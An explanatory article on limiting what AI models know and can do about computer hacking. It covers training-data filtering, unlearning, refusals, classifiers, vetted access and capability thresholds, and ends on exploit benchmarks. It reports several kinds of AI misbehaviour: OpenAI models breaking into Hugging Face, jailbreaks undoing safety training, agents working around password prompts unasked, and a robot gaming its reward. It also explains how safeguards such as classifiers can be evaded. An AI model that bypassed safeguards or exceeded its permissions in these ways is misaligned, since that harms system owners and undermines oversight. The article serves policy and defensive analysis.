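# Restricting what AI systems may know and do: hacking knowledge, dual use and access control

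## What does it mean to limit what an AI system knows or can do?

AI developers and governments limit what AI systems learn, which requests the systems help with, and what they can access while they work. Computer hacking has become the main case. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, which helps both people who defend computers and people who attack them. Some proposals would keep hacking material out of a model's training. Others would screen users' requests, check who the users are, or withhold certain models from the public. Several of these proposals rest on a broader claim that a machine that reads far faster than any person should not be free to know everything a person is allowed to know.

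### How a language model comes to know things

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict how a text continues. The weights start out random. The developer runs trillions of words from web pages, books and computer code through the model, and after each guess an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. Good guesses require information. For example, a model can reliably complete a sentence about the boiling point of water only if something in its weights corresponds to that fact. A model's knowledge, in this sense, is the information stored in its weights that it can use without looking anything up.

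Next, the developer trains the model on tasks. The developer shows it examples of good answers, then gives it problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a series of tests, and reinforces whatever led to success. At this stage, a model can learn skills that no document in its training explained.

Information can also reach a model without changing its weights. A user can paste a manual into the prompt (the text a model receives with a request), and the model can draw on it for the rest of the conversation. A developer can also connect the model to a browser or a command line and let it pursue a task over many steps, which makes it an agent. An agent can look up what the model never learned, try it out, read the error message and try again. So a model's capability, meaning what it can do with whatever information and tools it has, may go well beyond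 its knowledge.

Deleting a fact from a model is very different from deleting a file from a disk. A file can be erased without affecting its neighbours, but training spreads a fact over a great many weights, each of which also plays a part in much else. A capable model may also be able to work out a deleted fact from related material. For example, the training data on a flaw in a popular web server may include the maker's warning, a dozen blog posts, the faulty code, the repaired code, and thousands of pages on how programs manage memory. If the developer removes the warning and the blog posts, the model may still identify the flaw by comparing the two versions of the code. If the flaw was discovered after the developer finished collecting data, there is nothing to delete, and the model will first receive the information when somebody pastes it into a prompt.

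### Security terms, and four kinds of access

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not permit, such as read other people's files. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw. Once the software's maker learns of a vulnerability, it can write a patch, which corrects the faulty code but protects only the machines whose owners install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about and so has had no days to fix. In a penetration test, an organisation pays specialists to break into its own systems and report how they did it. The testers use the same exploits as criminals, so people in the field call such tools and knowledge dual-use.

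In a refusal, a model declines to help with a request, as it was trained to do. A classifier is a separate detector that reads requests, answers or the model's internal activity and can block or flag them. A legitimate request that it blocks is a false positive. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. ChatGPT's weights, by contrast, stay on the developer's machines, and users send requests over the internet.

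People who say that an AI should not "have access" to hacking may have any of four things in mind.

- The model's access to information: what was in its training data, what users put in the prompt, what it can look up.
- The model's access to tools and networks: whether it can run code, open a browser, or connect to other computers.
- Users' access to the model: who may send it requests, and with how many blocks in the way.
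- Users' access to the weights: who holds a copy of the model itself.

A developer can limit what an AI system can do without limiting what it knows. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, suspected that an unreleased model called Astra had become dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists steps including isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, stronger protection and encryption for the model's weights, and monitoring of its reasoning for risky actions. These steps restrict what Astra can access and who can take its weights, but none of the steps listed removes hacking knowledge from the model.

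### The path of a single request

Suppose a user asks a model for a working exploit for a vulnerability that has been public for some months. The same request, word for word, could come from an administrator checking whether the company's servers are still exposed, a penetration tester under contract, or a thief.

The first opportunity to limit what a model knows is before training, when a developer can filter the training data by removing chosen material, such as write-ups of exploits. Filtering can stop a model from reproducing an exploit from memory, but it cannot stop a user from supplying the removed material, or the model from working out the exploit using ordinary programming skill.

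If the model has already learned the material, the developer can try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge or skill. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes two techniques, unlearning and training a model on plausible falsehoods, as largely experimental and not widely used against hacking. The report comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Unlearning can weaken a particular skill, but it cannot guarantee that the skill is gone or that the model will not rebuild it from the knowledge it still has.

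The next safeguard is the model's trained behaviour. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of requests it should decline, then refine that behaviour with feedback from people or another AI system. They can also train it to give a partial answer that explains a security flaw and how to patch it but omits the working attack. Refusals can stop a thief who asks plainly, but they cannot stop everyone, because the ability is still in the model's weights. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that safety training changes surface behaviour, and that further training or prompts designed to defeat it (jailbreaks) can undo the change.

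A classifier adds a check that does not depend on the model's own behaviour. Some classifiers are language models instructed to look for signs of misuse. Others are trained on thousands of labelled requests. The ones that need the least computation, called probes, read the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. A classifier can catch an exploit that the model was about to provide, but it has no direct access to the user's intent. It therefore misses a harmful job that someone has split into innocent-looking pieces, and it sometimes stops an administrator doing legitimate work.

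An identity check supplies some of the information about the user that a classifier lacks. Under trusted access, a developer gives verified users a model with fewer blocks than the public gets. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has several tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* shows how models responded under four arrangements to one request, for code that gets past a computer's protection of stored secrets. A specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, complied for a user in the Red tier. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused both with its ordinary safeguards on and for a user in the Blue tier. An older specialised model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, also refused, even though the user had Red access, so vetting a user does not by itself remove the refusals trained into a model. An identity check can give a penetration tester access while keeping strangers out, but it cannot stop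 a vetted user from later misusing the model or an impostor from using convincing documents.

An exploit that an AI system writes is only text until it is run. An agent could run it if its operator has given it a command line and a network connection. Tool permissions can stop the agent from launching the attack, but the user can still copy the code and run it somewhere else.

Every limit from the classifier onwards works only if the request passes through the developer's computers. If the developer has published the weights, users can run the model on their own computers without a classifier or identity check, and can train it to stop refusing. Keeping the weights private can keep the other limits in force, but it cannot bring back a copy that someone has already taken or stop users from choosing another developer's open-weight model.

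Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, whether a person or an AI system wrote the exploit, and newer laws also apply to AI developers. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One risk it addresses is that a model will enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks by making them much easier for newcomers. The law can punish attackers and require developers to maintain their own limits, but it cannot undo a break-in or do much about an attacker whom no court can reach.

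Developers combine several of these limits because each one sometimes fails. The combined limits also slow down honest users, and developers have no reason to apply them all to a weak model.

### Capability thresholds

The big developers publish safety frameworks that specify in advance which abilities will trigger which additional restrictions on a model. The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' frameworks as they stood in January 2026 and weighed four ways to set the trigger. The amount of computing power used in training is easy to measure, but more of it does not always mean more danger. A threshold based on the level of risk addresses the main concern directly, but nobody can estimate that level reliably. A threshold based on an outcome, such as the takeover of a well-defended company's network, links the model to real damage but is hard to test realistically. Most members use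 thresholds based on capabilities, because these are a fair proxy for risk that developers can at least try to measure.

Two thresholds recur. The first is what developers call non-expert uplift, where a model significantly helps people with little training carry out sophisticated attacks. The second is the ability to conduct an attack from start to finish with no human involved. Nearly every member also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major step, because patches offer no protection against a flaw that nobody has reported.

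Developers word their thresholds differently. Amazon describes a moderately skilled attacker with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive work. Microsoft has four levels, from Low to Critical. Meta describes outcomes, such as the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can patch them. Several firms base their thresholds on "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, but the Forum acknowledges that the industry has no agreed meaning for those words, so each developer has to use its judgement. The thresholds also largely leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception because it covers expert attackers as well as novices.

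Tests of whether a model has reached a threshold can confuse knowledge with capability. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. A model may score highly because it is skilled, or only because its training data included published solutions. Larger simulated networks are more realistic but usually have no active defenders. The Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence, but concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is sufficient.

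OpenAI's levels have had the most consequences so far. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The High level in cybersecurity roughly covers a large increase in the kinds of attacks that already happen. A model reaches it by removing existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, which it could do by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The Critical level roughly covers threats with no ready precedent. A model reaches it if, without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against such targets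 given only a general goal.

For a High model, OpenAI commits to security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and, before large-scale internal use, safeguards against the model acting contrary to its operators' intentions. For a Critical model, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

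OpenAI first applied both levels to its models in 2026. In December 2025, it reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that its models' capture-the-flag scores had risen from 27% to 76% in three months, and said it was preparing for capabilities to keep rising. The first model it treated as High was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, and OpenAI's system card presents the classification as a precaution. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it made Astra the first model classified as Critical. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with the most advanced hacking functions reserved for a small group of testers, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). A second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, went to selected vetted customers on 5 November,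 according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

A model can thus be rated Critical and still be on sale. Under the 2025 version of the framework, the label describes what the model can do, and OpenAI judges separately whether the safeguards make release acceptable. Under the first version, a beta from December 2023, OpenAI would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. That rule might still have allowed Astra's release, since good enough safeguards could have lowered its score.

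It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept to the word "halt". It paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and it held back a larger training run until 28 August. It also suspended internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. The 2025 text left the Critical standard for OpenAI to write later, so outsiders have little to measure these pauses against. OpenAI also decides internally whether safeguards suffice. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

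## Should a machine that reads faster be free to know whatever people may know?

Capability thresholds trigger restrictions after a model has become dangerous. A more sweeping view would limit what the model reads in the first place, on the grounds that a machine that reads so quickly should not be as free to learn as a person. People usually argue for only parts of this view, and no single author appears to have set out the whole argument, so the version below is a reconstruction.

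1. People may read almost any published text, including detailed accounts of how to break into computers.
2. This freedom is safe largely because readers are human. They have little time, they forget, they need years of practice to use what they read, and few of them are both skilled and malicious.
3. AI systems lack these limits.
4. A permission that is safe only under certain conditions does not carry over to cases where those conditions fail.
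5. Therefore the freedom to read does not carry over to AI systems.

The conclusion only removes the default that a machine may know whatever people may know, without establishing a new rule. To justify a ban on hacking material, someone would also have to show that the material does more harm than good inside a model, and that leaving it out works.

Premise 2 is the easiest to dispute. Free societies have other reasons for letting people read, such as distrust of censors, respect for readers' judgement, and the practice of punishing break-ins rather than the study of them. These reasons would still hold if people could read a thousand times faster. But they are reasons for leaving people alone, and they apply to a machine mainly through the people who build and use it.

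The closest published statement of the argument comes from copyright law. In *Copyright and the Training of Humans and Machines*, the law professor Robert Brauneis (2024) points out that American law gives authors strong control over copies of their work, much weaker control over showings and performances, and none over private showings. He argues that the law could be this lenient because viewers remember a work only imperfectly. If everyone could recall a page perfectly after one look, seeing it would be as good as owning a copy, and treating the two differently would make little sense. Software that builds a model isn't bound by the limits of human memory, so in his view a developer cannot excuse its copying by claiming that the computer was merely reading.

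Brauneis defends versions of premises 2, 3 and 4, but he is concerned with authors' control over their work and their income from it. Whether the same reasoning applies to safety depends on which human limits protect people from hackers.

### How much more does a model read?

Meta reported training Llama 3, a model it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and 15 trillion of them are roughly 11 trillion words. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day reads about 44 million words a year, and would need about 250,000 years to read the training text.

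Brauneis calculates that a person who never slept would take 76,000 years to read 10 trillion words. He bases his estimate of the training data for GPT-4, the OpenAI model in his example, on an archived tweet.

The arithmetic is correct, but it compares one reader with a building full of processors working in parallel. A quarter of a million people could finish the same text in a year. A billion people each reading for fifteen minutes a day get through about 1,400 trillion words a year, more than a hundred times what Llama 3 processed. The model is unusual because it brings the results together in one place, whereas each of the billion people knows only a small part of what they all read.

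Most of the 11 trillion words also have nothing to do with hacking. If a thorough education in the subject takes fifty textbooks of 100,000 words each, a full-time reader would finish them in about six weeks. The amount of reading has never kept people from becoming hackers. Practice and learning to notice what the books leave out take much longer. The quarter of a million years is therefore mostly a result of how developers train language models and does little to explain why a model might be dangerous.

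### Which difference matters?

The security technologist Bruce Schneier gives a better account of the danger in *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021). He uses "hacking" to mean any clever use of a system that its designers did not intend, so a tax loophole counts as a vulnerability. He argues that computers change the speed, scale and scope of hacking. High-frequency traders do what traders have always done, but so fast that it becomes a different activity. The automated service DoNotPay has helped overturn hundreds of thousands of parking tickets, far more than any lawyer could contest. Because computers are everywhere, a new technique may work in many places at once.

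Until now, Schneier writes, finding a new hack has taken expertise, time, creativity and luck. Hackers also worry about punishment and their reputations. Institutions developed to deal with people who have those limits. A software company can fix a flaw quickly once it learns of it, but closing a tax loophole may require an act of Congress, and no government could cope with thousands of new loopholes at once. This gives a reason for premise 2. In 2021 Schneier called a world full of AI hackers a science-fiction problem, though not a stupid one, and five years later OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

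Schneier's account still leaves several differences between people and machines tangled together, and they call for different remedies.

A model's speed matters most after its training is over. When a software maker releases a patch, administrators hurry to install it, while attackers can study it to find the flaw. If an attacker's model can write an exploit in an hour instead of a month, administrators lose most of their head start. Filtering the training data would not help, since the patch is newer than the data.

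Stored text becomes dangerous when a person or machine can put it to use, so retention by itself matters less than it may seem. Brauneis thinks a model's memory may resemble a person's in that both hold mostly patterns rather than exact text, though he allows that models may memorise more word for word. Even perfect retention causes little worry by itself, as when a laptop stores an entire library.

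A model's ability to combine what it has read is harder to dismiss, and of all its differences from a human reader, this one has the most to do with knowledge itself. A staff list on a company's website, a default setting in a manual and an old bug report may each be harmless, but together they may show a way into the company's systems. A model that has processed all three might connect them, whereas a person who came across them years apart probably never would.

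Training each expert hacker takes years, but a developer with a capable model and enough computers can run thousands of copies the same day. Defenders gain from this too, but they have to protect every machine, because an attacker needs only one that was overlooked.

An AI agent with a command line can also use what it knows to break into systems, which a textbook cannot do. A human accomplice might refuse, get frightened or talk to the police. An agent might refuse too, but only if its training to refuse works in that situation.

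Schneier is more concerned that AI systems do not share the norms and assumptions that steer people away from certain solutions. "They're a different animal," he told Harvard Magazine in *Prepare for AI Hackers*. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner trained it to avoid triggering its bumper sensors. The sensors were on the front, so it learned to drive backwards, without any text about cheating in its training. If the danger is of this kind, removing hacking manuals from the training data will not prevent it. Schneier's account therefore supports premise 3 but offers little support for withholding knowledge as the remedy.

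Copying and action seem to matter most. Both depend on how people deploy a model, and a developer can limit both without removing anything the model has learned. Combination is the strongest argument for limiting knowledge, and courts have a longer record on it than on the other differences.

### When gathering public facts changes their legal status

The U.S. Supreme Court has held more than once that public access to individual pieces of information does not guarantee access to the whole collection. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), a television correspondent and a journalists' association had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Entries in such a record generally come from public documents, which a determined reporter could find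 by visiting courthouses and police stations. The Court still let the FBI withhold the compiled record. It reasoned that scattered files have a "practical obscurity" that a computerised summary would destroy.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) comes even closer to the argument about machines. The FBI had obtained 127 days of phone-location records for Timothy Carpenter, a suspect in a series of shop robberies. Police need no warrant to follow a suspect along a public street, but the Court held, by five votes to four, that they generally need one for records like these. Chief Justice John Roberts observed that officers had rarely followed anyone for long, because doing so was difficult and expensive. Letting police follow suspects without a warrant had seemed tolerable partly because of that expense, and the Court declined to extend the permission to a technology that made the same surveillance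 cheap. This reasoning matches premises 2 and 4 almost exactly.

The two cases offer weaker support for the conclusion because they protect people's privacy and concern what the government may release or collect. An exploit describes software, which has no privacy to protect. Neither ruling stops private companies from gathering public facts, as data brokers do.

The remedies were also selective. The courthouse files stayed open, and police can still obtain location records if they convince a judge they have cause. Applying that approach to hacking would mean asking who wants the assembled information and why, which looks much more like trusted access than like a model that has never learned the subject.

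### Is training like reading?

The comparison between machine and human reading came before American courts in 2025, in lawsuits by authors whose books AI developers had copied for training. The developers relied on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

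In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) held that training on their books was fair use. Judge William Alsup accepted the comparison with human readers, reasoning that people read books, remember them and draw on them when they write, and that it would be "unthinkable" to charge a reader each time.

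The authors had also argued that computers should not be allowed to do what people do, which is nearly the argument of this section. Alsup gave it little direct attention. He distinguished the ruling they cited, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, because the AI system in that case found existing court opinions on a given legal topic, in competition with Thomson Reuters' own search tool, and did not write anything new. He was willing to assume that Anthropic's models had memorised a great deal, but this made no difference to him because the authors did not claim that any infringing text had reached users.

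Alsup ruled against Anthropic on another point, holding that training did not excuse the company for keeping millions of pirated books in a permanent library. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, before an appeals court had reviewed Alsup's reasoning on training.

Judge Alsup had likened the harm to authors' sales to the effect of teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces competitors. Two days after his ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court called this analogy "inapt" in *Kadrey v. Meta*, *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). He reasoned that one person with a language model can produce countless competing books in a tiny fraction of the time it would otherwise take. His objection concerns the model's output and doesn't depend on how fast it reads.

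Meta still won, because the thirteen authors had barely argued that its models would flood the market and had offered no evidence of it. Chhabria warned that his ruling did not make such training lawful in general. Neither order binds other judges, because both came from a trial court.

In May 2025, a month before both rulings, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training* had also rejected the analogy with human readers, for two reasons. First, learning does not excuse unlimited copying by people either, so a student may not copy every book in the library to get an education. Second, people keep imperfect impressions, coloured by their own histories, while training involves perfect copies and produces a model that creates at superhuman speed and scale. The Copyright Office still expects training on a large and varied collection to be "transformative"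 in many cases, which favours fair use, so rejecting the analogy does not settle whether training is fair use.

None of these positions would forbid a machine to know something. A developer that loses on fair use often has to buy a licence, as Chhabria noted, and has to stop only if it can't or won't pay. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* uses premise 3, that AI systems process information far faster and more cheaply than people, to argue for a new right for copyright holders to license AI training, which would also lead to payment.

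Copyright is also the wrong tool for containing a technique, because it protects the wording of a hacking manual but not the method. A developer could commission a new description of the method and train on that. The 2025 disagreement is relevant to premise 4, because Chhabria and the Copyright Office both denied that a machine may do something merely because people may. They were deciding who gets paid, though, so a security rule would need a different justification.

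### Who decides what an AI system reads?

The two lawsuits also show that employees, rather than the models, chose the training data. About two-thirds of the data for Meta's first two Llama models came from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that collects web pages. Meta added Wikipedia, computer code and collections of books, and its staff pressed for more books because long, well-written texts made better training material, according to Chhabria's order. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, according to Alsup's order.

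The freedom in training belongs to the developer, so it is inaccurate to describe a model as "free to know whatever it wants". A limit on training data is a limit on a company, much like a rule about what a laboratory may keep in its freezers.

The phrase "free to know" fits an agent better. Given a task, an agent writes its own search queries and decides which pages to open. If it gets stuck, it may look for a way around a password prompt without being asked. The operator can record or block those searches as they happen, which is impossible for a fact already in the model's weights.

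Someone could reasonably accept the argument in one case and reject it in the other. A developer might train a model on security textbooks so that it writes safer code but still forbid an agent that books flights from searching for exploits.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the usual term for the general problem, "information hazard", in *Information Hazards* (2011). It means the risk that true information, if it spreads, will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom set aside false information, which can also do harm.

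Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The equivalent in hacking is a working exploit. An idea hazard is a general idea that someone with the right preparation can use without being given the details. Sometimes it is enough to show that a thing can be done. A security researcher who announces only that a certain kind of chip leaks secrets has still told other specialists where to look.

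An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public. An attacker has many ways to do harm and does not know which will work best, so anyone who points out the most promising ones has done part of the attacker's work. Bostrom noted that the better defenders identify their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

This third hazard is a better description of what a capable model adds than reading speed is. Public databases list a very large number of known vulnerabilities, and most are useless against any particular target. A model that picks out the few that matter saves the attacker the search without revealing any secret. It can save an administrator the same search, and the question and answer can be the same in both cases.

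Bostrom said explicitly that he was only cataloguing the harms information can cause. He did not estimate how common they are or weigh them against information's benefits, so his paper cannot by itself justify a restriction. He also warned that clumsy secrecy often backfires, since an adversary may infer that a hidden idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller when Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

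### Objections from free inquiry

Critics of any limit can point out that the facts are already public. The attention hazard partly answers them, because choosing and assembling public facts can help an attacker. But if a search engine returns the same explanation in seconds, a model that withholds it barely slows an attacker and still fails a student. The objection is strong against blocking explanations but much weaker against blocking a finished plan of attack on a named network.

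Restricting the machine also restricts its users, who may have a right to receive information even if the machine has no right to provide it. American law recognises a similar right. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the addressees' rights, so it did not have to decide whether a foreign government had any.

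The Constitution restrains governments, but a private company may legally decline whatever requests it likes, and a user whom one model refuses can often read the original source. Such refusals would be more worrying if most people came to do their reading through a few companies' models. *Lamont* would matter a great deal if a legislature made the limits compulsory, because the Court in that case found even a reply card too heavy a burden. A statute that made people register before an AI system could explain a published security flaw might face the same objection. A statute that covered only working attack code would be easier to defend, because it would leave the explanation available.

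Keeping AI systems ignorant of hacking can also reduce safety. A coding assistant that has never learned how attackers exploit memory errors may write such errors into new software or overlook them when reviewing old software. Engineers also need attack code to train systems that detect it. In the interview with Harvard Magazine, Schneier suggested that AI hackers could become a first line of defence by searching systems for vulnerabilities before deployment. An AI system could hardly do this without knowing about hacking.

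Supporters of limits can answer that vetted defenders should get a well-informed model and the public a less informed one. That may suit a bank's security team, but it does little for a volunteer who uses the public model to maintain a small piece of free software on which thousands of companies depend. The answer also assumes that developers can remove knowledge useful for attack while keeping knowledge useful for defence, an assumption that only experiments can confirm.

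Finally, someone has to decide what AI systems may not know. Societies already limit some knowledge on purpose, and Bostrom's examples include protecting national security, trade secrets, patients' anonymity and the impartiality of juries. Training sets aren't neutral either, as Meta's pursuit of books shows. But a judge who keeps evidence from a jury follows published rules and can be overruled on appeal, while a developer that filters training data usually does so out of public view. A user who gets no answer cannot tell whether the company removed the fact or it was never in the data.

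The obvious remedy, publishing the list of removed topics, raises the attention hazard again, because attackers could use a precise list of the hacking techniques that a leading developer considers most dangerous as a guide to what to learn. A developer could instead publish only broad categories and show the details to outside reviewers in confidence, but somebody would have to choose those reviewers, and the public would have to trust them.

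## Why is hacking knowledge hard to divide into safe and dangerous?

An AI company that wants to remove the knowledge attackers use but keep what defenders use must tell the two kinds of knowledge apart. This is hard because most hacking knowledge is about mistakes in software, and attackers and defenders study the same mistakes.

### One mistake, found by three people

Suppose a hospital's online booking program reserves enough memory for a surname of 64 letters, but copies in whatever arrives without checking the length. If somebody sends 500 letters, the first 64 fill the space and the other 436 overwrite whatever was stored next to it. Usually the program just crashes. But if the overwritten memory determines what the program does next, a sender who chooses the extra letters carefully may be able to take control of the program.

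For decades, programmers have written code that doesn't check the length of the text it receives. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that spread by itself across the early internet, entered some machines through a service with this flaw. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and many of them closely resemble the one the worm used. In OpenSC, a set of programs for smart cards, Claude found a routine that copied text of any length into a space of 32 bytes.

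Suppose a hospital's programmer, a penetration tester and a thief each suspect a flaw in the hospital's booking program. All three start by sending it unexpected input, or by reading the code for places where it copies input without checking the length. When the program crashes, they know they are close. They shorten the input until they find the length at which the crashes start, then work out what the extra characters overwrote in memory. So far an observer could not tell the three apart, and the same textbook would help them all equally.

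The programmer can stop here, because a line or two of code that rejects long surnames will fix the bug. She will probably also save the input that caused the crash, so that an automatic test can detect the bug if it returns. Security people call such an input a proof of concept.

The tester often has to go further. Taking a booking system offline is expensive, so the hospital's managers may first want to know whether the flaw could expose patients' records or only cause a crash. Under his contract, the tester builds a working exploit, runs it against a copy of the system and makes it do something harmless, such as open the calculator. The thief builds the same exploit and runs it against the hospital's live system. He then needs ways to stay hidden, keep his access and steal the records. The tester may need those too, if the hospital is paying him to find out whether its staff would notice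 an intruder.

A real technical boundary separates a proof of concept from an exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that a proof of concept shows that someone can reach a flaw, but not that an attacker could do any harm with it. An AI company could therefore allow help with the first and forbid help with the second. That rule would suit the programmer, but it would let the tester get help with only half the job. It would also protect the hospital less than it appears to, because the thief starts from a proof of concept too.

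An exploit's code doesn't show whether its use is authorised. The code may contain the target's address, but permission comes from the machine's owner, in a contract separate from the code. If a hospital cancels a penetration tester's contract on Thursday night, a test that was lawful on Thursday is a crime on Friday, even if the code is identical. Intent is even harder to determine from the code, and anyone can type that they are authorised.

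Some material is useful mainly for attack or mainly for defence. Code that encrypts a victim's files and displays a ransom note is of little use to defenders outside a research laboratory, and a lesson on how to check the length of an input is of little use to criminals. But most of what a security tester or a thief would pay for is useful to both.

### Publish, hide, or warn the maker first

Long before language models existed, security researchers disagreed about what someone who finds a flaw should do with that dangerous knowledge.

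After the Morris worm, the US government funded the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which took confidential reports of flaws and passed them to the software makers. Many researchers grew frustrated because makers could go months without acting on a report, while their customers did not know they were exposed. In 1993 some of these researchers started Bugtraq, a mailing list where members posted the full details of flaws, sometimes with a working exploit. Supporters of full disclosure argued that criminals might well know about a flaw already, that administrators could at least switch off a service they knew was faulty, and that public embarrassment pushed companies to fix flaws. Schneier was a prominent defender of this view.

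Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, made the opposing case in his 2001 essay *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. Several worms had just caused great damage by using flaws whose details researchers had published. Culp argued that administrators do not need to know how an exploit works to install a patch, so publishing exploit details mainly helps attackers.

Keeping hacking knowledge secret also has risks. The US National Security Agency (NSA) knew of a serious flaw in Windows and kept it for spying, then lost control of its exploit. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May, criminals or state hackers used it in WannaCry, a worm that shut down computers in British hospitals. The case supports arguments for both disclosure and secrecy, because the NSA's silence had left every Windows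 user exposed and publication armed the attackers. Neither fact does much to explain why some hospitals had not installed a patch that had been available to them for two months.

Most researchers now practise coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the maker privately and sets a deadline for publishing it. The deadline is usually 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the maker releases one sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic follows the same convention for flaws that Claude finds. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that before the company publishes a report, it releases a cryptographic fingerprint of it so that outsiders can later check that the details have not been altered.

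Under this compromise, nobody has to decide whether a description of a flaw is safe or dangerous in itself. The same text is dangerous before people install the patch and mostly educational afterwards. An AI company cannot easily copy the arrangement, because it fixes a model's training data on one date and then sells the model for months. The compromise also assumes that makers can write a patch within 90 days and that attackers won't find the flaw in the meantime, and capable models make both assumptions less reliable.

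### How hacking differs from biological weapons

AI companies usually list hacking and biological weapons side by side in their safety frameworks, but the two differ in how much physical skill an attacker needs, how quickly defenders can repair a weakness, and how fast attackers' and defenders' work spreads.

Other things being equal, withholding information should work better in biology than in hacking. Writing an exploit takes only a computer, and an AI agent can test each attempt within seconds, so it can rediscover much of what its training left out. Someone making a pathogen needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and may need weeks of experiments to discover a missing fact. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when its members sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, they harmed nobody because they had grown a strain used for vaccinating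 animals.

Software flaws are far easier to fix than vulnerabilities to disease. A software maker can write a patch in days and send it to every customer the same afternoon. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, but regulators authorised the first well-tested vaccines only that December, and much of the world waited longer still. Publishing a software flaw can prompt a patch that makes the information useless to attackers, while a published recipe for a pathogen may stay dangerous for years. This is the best reason for being more open about hacking than about biology, but it does not apply to the many machines that cannot be patched or are left unpatched. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, Schneier expects old flaws to persist in these machines.

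Anyone can copy an exploit perfectly and for free, so an attacker can use it on a million machines as easily as on one. A pathogen has to be grown and transported, although a contagious one spreads by itself once released and can't be recalled. But a patch can spread as fast as an exploit, whereas every dose of a vaccine has to be manufactured, shipped and injected. In software, much therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders act first.

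### How far can current models get?

Researchers can now measure the difference between what the hospital's programmer needs and what the thief needs. ExploitBench, a test built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs the code of web pages in Chrome and many other programs. An AI model receives a faulty version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must write an exploit. Software scores the attempt on 16 abilities in five tiers, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker likes.

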